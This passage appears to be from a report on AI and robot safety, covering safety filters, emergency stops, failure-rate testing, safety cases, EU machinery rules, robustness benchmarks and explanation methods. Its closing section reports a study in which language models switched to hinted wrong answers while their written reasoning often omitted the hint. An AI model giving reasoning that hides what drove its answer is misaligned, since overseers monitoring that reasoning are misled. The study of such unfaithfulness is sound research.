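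Another approach is to pair a complicated controller with a simple one and add a monitor that switches to the simple one when something goes wrong. In RAVEN II, the main software sends a regular pulse to the brake computer. If the software detects an excessive motor current, it stops the pulse, and the brake computer brings the robot to an emergency stop. The robot should also stop if the main software crashes, since a crashed program sends no pulse.

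Simple safety software is also easier to check thoroughly. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a design for inspecting rooms containing radioactive material, in which engineers apply formal methods (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) to the safety monitor. The proof doesn't cover hazards that the specification leaves out.

A safety filter intervenes more gently than an emergency stop. It changes the operator's command only as much as a safety limit requires, and then passes it to the robot. If *d* is the distance from the robot's hand to an obstacle, a basic filter applies this rule:

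approach speed ≤ γ × *d*

The designer chooses the constant γ (gamma). If γ is 2 per second and the hand is 0.10 metres from the obstacle, the highest permitted approach speed is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 metres per second. If the operator commands an approach speed of 0.30 metres per second, the system reduces it to 0.20. It does not change any sideways motion in the command, and it would allow the full 0.30 at a distance of 0.15 metres or more.

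If the operator keeps pushing, the permitted speed falls with the distance. The hand starts 10 centimetres from the obstacle and is 1.4 centimetres away after one second and 0.2 after two. In theory it never touches the obstacle, but a sensor error of a few millimetres could lead to contact, so designers often measure *d* from a safety margin in front of the obstacle.

The choice of γ is a compromise between responsiveness near objects and the braking required. The filter requires a deceleration equal to γ times the current speed. At 0.30 metres per second, a γ of 2 requires only 0.6 metres per second squared, but the robot feels sluggish near any object. A γ of 17.5 lets the operator keep full speed until the robot is 1.7 centimetres from the margin, but then requires about 5.3 metres per second squared, which some robots may be unable to achieve.

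The quantity *d* is a control barrier function, which stays positive while the system is safe. The filter limits how fast *d* can fall. With several joints and obstacles, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the operator's. Notomista and Cai (2021), in *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems*, showed in simulation how such a filter could correct a remote operator's commands.

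In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a γ of about 17.5 on a humanoid robot whose operator wore a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches without touching the other, and the filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the wrong switch and the walls. The robot operated the right switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one. In both failed rounds, the operator had changed the target. In a separate simulation of pressing a button, all nine runs finished safely with an extended version of the filter, compared with five of nine without a filter.

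These results are encouraging, but the test was low-risk because the switches carried no current. The filter used a map that the robot made with its head camera before the arm moved, so a person who stepped in front of the switches later would not have been on it. On the physical robot, the filter also protected only against contact by the tool, so the robot's elbow could still have hit something.

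A safety filter can override an operator's command when it is clearly unsafe. In an experiment in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a person deliberately tried to fly a drone into trees, and the filter slowed the drone and deflected it. But operators such as surgeons sometimes need to touch an object that a filter would normally protect. Liu and colleagues allowed contact with a chosen switch by removing it from the list of obstacles.

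Under shared control, two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. If the operator steers left around a post and the machine steers right, the average of their commands may lead straight into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore applies the safety filter after the two commands are merged.

### Tasks with no safe stop

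Many safeguards stop the robot as a last resort. Stopping is fine for an arm in a fenced factory cell, but in surgery an unresponsive robot is one of the three hazards on the RAVEN II list. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed US reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 and found 536 system errors during procedures. In 488 of these, the surgical team had to restart the robot, switch to another surgical method or reschedule the operation. About three and a half hours into one pancreas operation, repeated errors left the surgeon unable to control the arms, and the team switched to open surgery.

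Safety mechanisms can create hazards as well as prevent them. In one test of the RAVEN II surgical robot, researchers injected false messages that the brake computer was in emergency stop. In response, the main software entered emergency stop and stopped sending its pulse, which caused the brake computer to stop the robot. Both computers worked as designed, but in a real operation the stop could have left instruments stuck inside a patient.

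*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives other examples, including a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. It recommends a "minimum-risk" response that depends on the task, such as retreating slowly or putting down the load, so designers have to work out a response for each phase of a task. In Liu and colleagues' system, the arm returns to its starting position if the operator keeps pushing towards the wrong switch. That is sensible in front of a switch panel, but a surgical instrument that did the same while gripping a blood vessel could tear it.

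In surgery, the fallback has to include people. Converting to open surgery requires a bedside team who can remove the instruments and take over, which a surgeon in another city cannot do. Anyone who claims that a remote surgical robot is safe therefore has to specify who must be in the operating room.

### How much can testing show?

One way to show that a robot is safe is to run it for a long time and count dangerous failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). When none are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/*n*.

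To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer therefore needs about three million hours of operation without one. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a fleet of 100 would take almost three and a half. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A robot that only just meets the target will probably fail this test, because at a true rate of one failure per million hours, the chance of three million hours without a failure is 5%. At a rate ten times lower, the chance is 74%.

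Short trials can prove very little about rare failures. Liu and colleagues recorded no wrong switch operations in 12 rounds, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 22% per round.

The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. A new environment or a software update can change the failure rate, so a company that updates its robots every month may never collect three million relevant hours. Simulation can supply many more hours, but its results depend on how closely the simulated world matches the real one.

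Developers can gather evidence faster by testing parts of the system separately. To show that a safeguard misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous commands, they need about 3,000 staged trials without a miss, which might take weeks instead of centuries. They can combine that figure with the rate at which the model produces dangerous commands. The combined estimate depends on the trials being realistic and the failures being independent, and the developer has to defend both assumptions.

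### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. For the switching robot, the main claim might be that trained operators at a particular type of panel will operate the wrong switch less than once in 100,000 attempts. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would cover the filter, camera, fallback and operator training. The evidence listed at the Manchester workshop included explicit assumptions, coverage of fallback modes as well as normal operation, and a safety case started early in the design.

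A safety case suits new technology because it doesn't depend on an existing standard, and a reviewer can see which step of the argument lacks support. The main objection is that its author sets out to show that the system is safe. Leveson has warned that this encourages confirmation bias, because people tend to find the evidence they are looking for. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of flying.

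The safety case format did not prevent the Nimrod from getting a bad one, though defenders of the format can fairly argue that a good one would have exposed the danger. A safety case is probably not worth much unless someone independent tries to refute it and has the power to refuse approval.

Some researchers now want to use safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue for rethinking the foundations of these cases, drawing on a format long used in safety-critical industries. The "stated setting" is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a switching robot that works at known panels, because millions of people can use the model for almost anything. The worst harms may also be too rare for testing to rule out.

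In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI set that condition for itself, whereas a nuclear operator in Britain has to satisfy a regulator. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

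A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge.

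The draft bill places the burden of proof differently from a mandatory safety case. It would let a developer release a model when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, whereas a rule requiring an approved safety case would block release until the developer had shown that the model was safe enough. Such a rule could delay useful models for a long time, since there is no agreement yet on what a convincing safety case for a model would look like.

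### Robot standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

Robot makers have more guidance. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application, including the tool and the surrounding work area. This division makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be deadly with a blade. The 2025 edition also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including monitoring the distance between them and limiting the force of contact.

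Standards that treat cutting the power as a safe response don't suit humanoid robots. Without power, a fixed arm stays on its base, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto someone. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Liu and colleagues' experiments on arm control didn't test for falls while walking, because the robot stood in one place while the operator moved its arms.

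In the European Union, legal requirements will come mainly from the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive on the same day (Northern Ireland Assembly). Some older documents give 14 January, which an official correction changed to 20 January (IBF Solutions). Machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position.

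A machine with an AI vision system for detecting people could originally have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex to avoid duplicate obligations for AI safety components, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Manufacturers will now deal with AI mainly through the machinery rules.

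Those rules are incomplete because harmonised standards, which let a manufacturer presume that a product complies with the law, do not yet exist for AI in machinery. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks using current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology. Industry is also uneasy about the cybersecurity requirements, and CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) cites concern that people will interpret some of the safety requirements differently. Until these standards exist, the maker of a remotely operated humanoid will have to rely heavily on its own hazard analysis and test results.

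## When is an AI system robust, and how is robustness measured?

Customers use a humanoid robot under conditions other than those in which its maker tested it. Fields of AI also vary in how they interpret the word "robust", as *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) found. A claim that the robot is robust can therefore be tested only if it specifies a measure of performance, a lowest acceptable result and a range of changes in conditions. For example, a maker could claim that its robot still places 95% of parcels correctly when the warehouse lights are at half their usual brightness.

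### Types of change

A distribution shift is natural when it occurs without a fault or deliberate interference. Such a shift probably affected the sepsis model that performed much better at some hospitals than at others. A sensor fault gives the system inaccurate data, even if the world is just as it was in training. For example, a lens may be greasy, or a joint sensor may have drifted by two degrees.

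An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Any claim about adversarial robustness depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Finally, unusual use means giving the system tasks its developers did not expect, such as using a robot arm trained on cardboard boxes to sort wine glasses.

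Fog, a dirty lens or an attacker could produce the same blurred image, but how often the blur occurs, and when, depends on the cause. An attacker, unlike fog, may time the blur to do the most damage.

### Average and worst-case performance

Suppose *s*(*c*) is a system's success rate under condition *c*, and *w*(*c*) is the share of the time that the condition occurs. Average performance over a set of conditions is then:

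average = Σ *w*(*c*) × *s*(*c*)

A robot might pick up 99% of parcels in ordinary light, 80% in dim light and 20% when the sun shines into its camera. If the tester gives the three conditions equal weight, the average is 66%. If the light is ordinary 90% of the time, dim 9% and glaring 1%, the average is 96.5%. Both averages are correct, but only the second can be used to estimate how many parcels the robot will fail to pick up in a year.

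Many benchmarks give every kind of change equal weight because nobody knows the real weights. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests robot controllers under 22 kinds of change at three levels of severity, on 40 tasks with five random starts each. This makes 13,200 trials per controller. Ten of the 22 changes affect the camera image, so vision accounts for 45% of the overall score. A factory with steady lighting and an unreliable network would need different weights.

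Worst-case performance is the lowest success rate under any change within a set bound:

worst case = min *s*(*x* + δ), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the normal input, δ is a change to it, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Testers can't try every δ. Any failure they find shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but finding none may mean that they didn't search well enough. Only a proof can show that no allowed δ causes a failure.

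Average performance is the right measure for planning ordinary work, where changes come at roughly known rates and each failure does little harm. Worst-case performance is the right measure when an opponent chooses the change or when a single failure would be unacceptable. However, the worst-case score depends heavily on ε, the bound on the size of the change. If ε is large enough, every vision system scores zero, because the attacker could black out the picture.

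### What one guarantee covers

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a worst-case guarantee that applies to any image classifier. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, no change to the image smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result:

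*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and for *p* = 0.99 that number is 2.326. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58.

The guarantee works because noise makes an image and a slightly altered version of it hard to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues showed that a change of size *d* can lower the winning answer's probability no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). For a change of 0.3, this limit is Φ(2.326 − 1.2), or about 0.87, so the same answer still wins. For a change of 0.58, the probability could fall to one half, and another answer could win.

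The user has to estimate *p* because its exact value is unknown. If the classifier gives the same answer for 299 noisy copies of an image, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Running the classifier 299 times for each image may be too slow for a robot that has to react several times a second.

The radius is also very small compared with most physical changes. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. Brightening all of them by 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual 256-step scale, is enough to reach the radius.

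If somebody knocks the camera, every edge in the picture shifts. Even if only 1% of the values change, by 0.3 each, the distance is 11.6, or 20 times the certified radius. The guarantee is therefore useful against faint tampering but almost no help in predicting the effect of a changed camera angle. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct.

### Tests of robot controllers

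Researchers mostly rely on tests to measure robustness to changes like a moved camera. Much of this work concerns vision-language-action models, which are trained controllers, or policies, that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many policies now succeed at these tasks more than 90% of the time.

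In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that those scores overstate what the policies can do, because the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. When they moved the objects or changed the task, the success rates of two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero. A newer policy, π0.5, succeeded at most 38% of the time when objects were moved. In one test, they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the policy was supposed to pick up, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. In another, they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

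This looks like memorisation, although a later benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), cautions that such observations do not prove it by themselves.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions in tests of ten policies. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of them.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Different camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
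| Different starting position of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Different lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Different background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Noisy or blurred image | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Different object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Three policies with nearly equal original scores get very different scores once conditions change. Changes to the camera and the arm's starting position generally lower scores the most, probably because both alter the geometry that links what the camera records to how the arm must move. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one scored only 16.8% from a new viewpoint.

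The scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions is perfectly robust to rewording, while a buyer wants one that follows them. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked policies for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to fetch the original object.

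Average success rates also hide weaknesses to particular changes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the success rates of seven policies fell from 79–97% to 40–63% when conditions changed. OpenVLA-OFT kept just over half of its original success rate on average across all 22 changes, but only 0.4% of it when the instruction contained distracting text. Partly blocking the camera's view reduced success the most overall, and late commands reduced it more than dropped ones for every policy.

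Robustness also depends on when a change occurs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, some present from the start and others introduced while the robot was moving. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6% of trials when the camera was changed beforehand and 61% when it was changed midway. When the place where the object had to go was moved, the policy did better with an early change (57%) than a late one (29%).

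Two changes together can reduce a policy's success rate much more than either change alone. Five policies succeeded in at least about 70% of trials under each change separately. If the two changes caused failures independently, the policies would have succeeded in roughly 63% to 87% of trials under both, but they succeeded in only 9% to 13%. However, the test had eight tasks and these rates are all close to one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks practically impossible.

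### Have newer policies closed the gap?

The gap has narrowed on LIBERO-Plus. Leaderboard figures in *Leap-VLA* (2026) put OpenVLA-OFT's overall score at 69.6%. Three reports from October 2026 give higher overall scores: *ObjDream* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested a policy called ABot-M0.

| Policy | Original tasks | All LIBERO-Plus changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% |
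| ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| *ObjDream* | 98.6% | 84.4% |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 87.8% |

Changes in camera viewpoint still cause many failures. The ΔWAM policy succeeded in 96% of trials with a new starting position for the arm but in only 61% with a new camera viewpoint, hardly better than OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. The policy in *Leap-VLA* reached 77% on camera changes but did no better than OpenVLA-OFT overall. Another 2026 policy, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), dropped 79 percentage points to 9.8% when the camera moved.

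On LIBERO-PRO, a harder benchmark, the policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeded in only 8.8% of trials with moved objects and 5.0% with changed tasks, compared with 98.4% of the original trials. The small policy in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) has the best result for a policy of this kind, averaging about 59% with moved objects and 52% with changed tasks, whereas π0.5 scores 21% and 1% on the leaderboard.

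Part of that difference comes from the scoring. The benchmark's usual software can give a policy the old instruction but check for the new goal, so a policy that follows its instruction fails. When an independent tester gave π0.5 the right instruction, its score on changed tasks rose to 26%. Singh and Kanjilal disclose this, which makes their remaining lead more credible, but they trained each version of their policy only once.

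ASPIRE, which takes a different approach, may have come closer. In this system, a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task. Singh and Kanjilal report that with its strongest model, ASPIRE comes close to full success on the same two kinds of change. It used depth measurements and its own test layouts, so its results are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. In one comparison, the best models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 for each task.

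### Simulated and physical trials

All these scores come from simulation, where a tester can repeat a task and change only one thing. Doing this with a physical robot is slow. If each trial took two minutes, including putting the objects back, the 13,200 trials that Chen and colleagues ran for each policy would take 440 hours, or 11 working weeks. A tester who had time for only 20 trials and saw 10 successes would measure a success rate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

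A simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in, so it may omit effects such as a gripper wearing smooth or cables tugging on the arm. A sensible compromise is to use simulation to find the most damaging changes and reserve physical trials for those.

Some improvements in simulation may not transfer to physical robots at all. The RageVLA policy locates objects with a precisely calibrated camera and a detector trained on exact positions from the simulator. A physical robot would need another source for those positions and for the calibration. When Singh and Kanjilal gave the policy wrong object positions but correct camera images, its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

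Success rates also don't measure how the robot moves. An arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the right cupboard may still count as successful, which is one reason a robust robot isn't necessarily safe. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compared successful runs before and after various changes. After a camera change, π0.5 often had about the same success rate as another policy, VLANeXt, but its movements deteriorated much more.

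Robustness is only part of what a factory needs from a robot model. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety and speed of response. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. Because a language model helped with the ratings, they are better evidence about the field as a whole than about any single model, although the team checked them against expert judgements.

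### Ways to make a system more robust, and their costs

The most direct way to improve robustness is to vary the training data. Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated every object in their simulated demonstrations, changed the surroundings and reworded the instructions, which gave them 132,610 training runs. When they moved the target object by 28 centimetres along one axis, their policy succeeded in 86.5% of trials, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. They did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and their policy did worse than several older ones when the objects' appearance changed.

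Retraining can work with few examples if they match the problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* retrained π0.5 on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, then tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 20% to 96% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8% to 21% with a miscalibrated camera.

A model that is robust to the changes in one test may not be robust to those in another. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2% under the changes that LIBERO-Pro2.0 makes before the robot starts. A comparable version without that training averaged 59.3%.

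Developers can defend a model against deliberate attacks with adversarial training, which means training it on inputs altered to cause errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues tried this on a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from below 4% to about 46%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95% to 87%. Randomised smoothing can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 on a large photo collection, that accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

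Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inevitable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple constructed problem where the loss is inevitable, because the most accurate classifier has to rely on many weak clues that a small adversarial change can reverse. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that in real image collections, pictures of different classes differ by more than attackers are normally assumed to change a picture. A classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on those pictures, which suggests that much of the loss comes from current training methods and might shrink as they improve.

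Making a policy robust to natural changes already seems to reduce its accuracy on the original tasks only slightly. The policy in *ΔWAM* had the highest overall LIBERO-Plus score in its comparison and came within half a point of the best score on the original tasks. Singh and Kanjilal's policy succeeded in 96% of the original trials, two or three points below the best. They argue that it scored lower because it could not memorise the original layouts. If they are right, part of the lost accuracy had little value because it depended on memorising those layouts.

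Another option is to detect inputs on which the system is likely to fail and have it abstain, perhaps by stopping or asking a person. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 picks a day, of which 20 involve something unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones would produce 67 requests for help, 49 of them needless, and still miss two unfamiliar cases. Raising the threshold for flagging a case would reduce the needless requests, which can overwhelm an operator, but the detector would also miss more unfamiliar cases.

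Pausing a robot after an unexpected change can raise or lower its success rate, depending on the policy controlling it. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing raised the success rates of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points, perhaps because some disturbances passed, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16 points. The researchers introduced the changes themselves, whereas a deployed robot would have to detect a change before pausing.

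### What auditors say they need

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements for a robustness audit from 74 published studies, then asked 128 practitioners to rate them in summer 2026. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement. An audit first needs a precise claim that defines the system, the types of change it should withstand, the pass mark and anything the audit excludes. The auditor must also be independent of the developer and have enough test data on rare conditions and on the groups of people the system affects.

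Access largely determines what an auditor can conclude. With black-box access, the auditor can only supply inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access adds documents, training data and the developer's own test results. The LIBERO tests suggest that outside-the-box access matters most for robots. An auditor who sees a policy succeed in 97% of trials must also know which layouts it was trained on to judge whether it would cope with a new one.

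Auditors also want developers to measure other properties, such as accuracy and privacy, before and after any attempt to improve robustness, in case this makes them worse. They want a new assessment whenever the model, its data or its surroundings change. Practitioners added a 44th requirement, which covers models, software and services from outside suppliers. If an auditor can't inspect a supplier's vision model, the audit report should explain how that limits its conclusions.

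Agreeing with a list in a survey is easy, and nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow these requirements find more faults. Auditors still need an agreed method, however. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, but it doesn't specify, for example, how to test a robot whose camera has moved by five degrees, or how often that robot has to succeed. Providers that break their obligations under the Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

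## What does an explanation of an AI system show, and is it true?

Robustness tests can show that a robot fails when someone moves its camera, but not what the robot was relying on in the picture. An engineer needs an explanation to find that out. There are several kinds of explanation, suited to different questions and different people.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Who can use it |
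|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | How does the model reach its output in every case? | Anyone who can follow its rules, including a court |
| Scores for the influence of each input | How far did each input raise or lower this output? | Engineers and auditors looking for a faulty input or an odd dependence |
| Counterfactual | What change to the inputs would have changed the output? | The person the decision affects |
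| The model's written reasoning | What steps did the model write down before its answer? | Users, and people or software monitoring the model |
| Study of internal representations | What information was present inside the model at that point? | Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers |

Counterfactual explanations are often the easiest to act on. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points, and its model adds 4 points for each $1,000 of income and 10 for each year in the same job. An applicant with 580 points would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, or with two more years in her job. She might also have got it with a different postcode. These statements can all be true, and the bank chooses which to send her.

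### How influence scores work

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP and LIME are the most common explanation methods in practice. Both alter a model's inputs and record how its output changes. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players.

Take a robot that calculates a "stop" score from a camera, A, and a range sensor, B. The score is 0.1 with neither input, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

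A = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = ½ × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5

B = ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = ½ × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

The attribution leaves out how the inputs work together. Separately, the camera adds 0.4 and the range sensor 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The calculation splits the extra 0.2 equally between them. A second robot might score 0.1 with neither input, 0.6 with the camera, 0.4 with the range sensor and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.5 and 0.3, so an engineer who had only the attributions could not tell the two robots apart. But they can behave differently. If both stop at any score above 0.55 and their range sensors break, the second robot still stops, at 0.6, while the first drives on, at 0.5.

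Most models need a value for every input, so to test a model "without the camera", the software has to substitute something for the camera image, such as a blank image or a picture from another moment. The choice of substitute can change the scores. Some substitutes create combinations that never occur in use, such as a picture of a person one metre away with a range reading of ten metres. Rawal and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME assume a model responds to such artificial data much as it does to real data.

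Computation is another limit. The number of input combinations grows from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20, so SHAP tests only a sample. By default, it runs a language model 500 extra times to explain one output, and LIME runs it 5,000 extra times.

Two methods can even give opposite directions for the same effect. Rawal and colleagues used SHAP and their own method, Rule of Thumb, to explain a diabetes model's estimate that a 30-year-old had a 23.5% chance of the disease. The patient's age raised the estimate according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. SHAP measures how the output changes when the age moves from its average to 30, while Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing that a patient is 30 should change someone's guess about the output. Both answers may be correct, but a doctor who received only one would probably take it as the effect of age.

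### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. People can't judge it by reading the explanation, because one that matches their own reasoning looks right whether or not the model worked that way. Rawal and colleagues compared the passages that several methods highlighted in court judgments with those that human annotators considered important. Random highlighting scored 0.47, Rule of Thumb 0.77 and SHAP 0.74. The two methods' scores are good for plausibility, but if the model had relied on irrelevant wording, a faithful explanation would have scored badly because it would have highlighted that wording.

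Auditors who cannot run a company's model as often as they need sometimes train a copy on its recorded outputs and explain the copy instead. Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation can change with the choice of copy, so a company could reasonably dispute what the auditor found.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, describes an early test of faithfulness that needed little human judgement. The team examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A faithful explanation should have changed too. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the team randomised the later layers.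 Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would without any classifier. Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the model, so a map that passes can still highlight the wrong things.

### Testing a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. They generate these steps as they generate any other text, and the steps may leave out what determined the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

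Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true by introducing a cause for its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint.

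The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The type of hint mattered, but so did the method of counting:

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, judged by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
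| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counted any matching keyword in the reasoning as an acknowledgement, even if it came from a passing mention of the professor. This probably explains the gap of 43 percentage points for that hint. A single "faithfulness rate" for a model therefore means little unless the tester explains what counted as an acknowledgement.

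Some of the switches may have happened by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the first position, produced 186 switches. If chance also produced 186 switches under the "earlier answer" hint, the models acknowledged that hint in about 50% of the switches it caused, rather than 35.5%.

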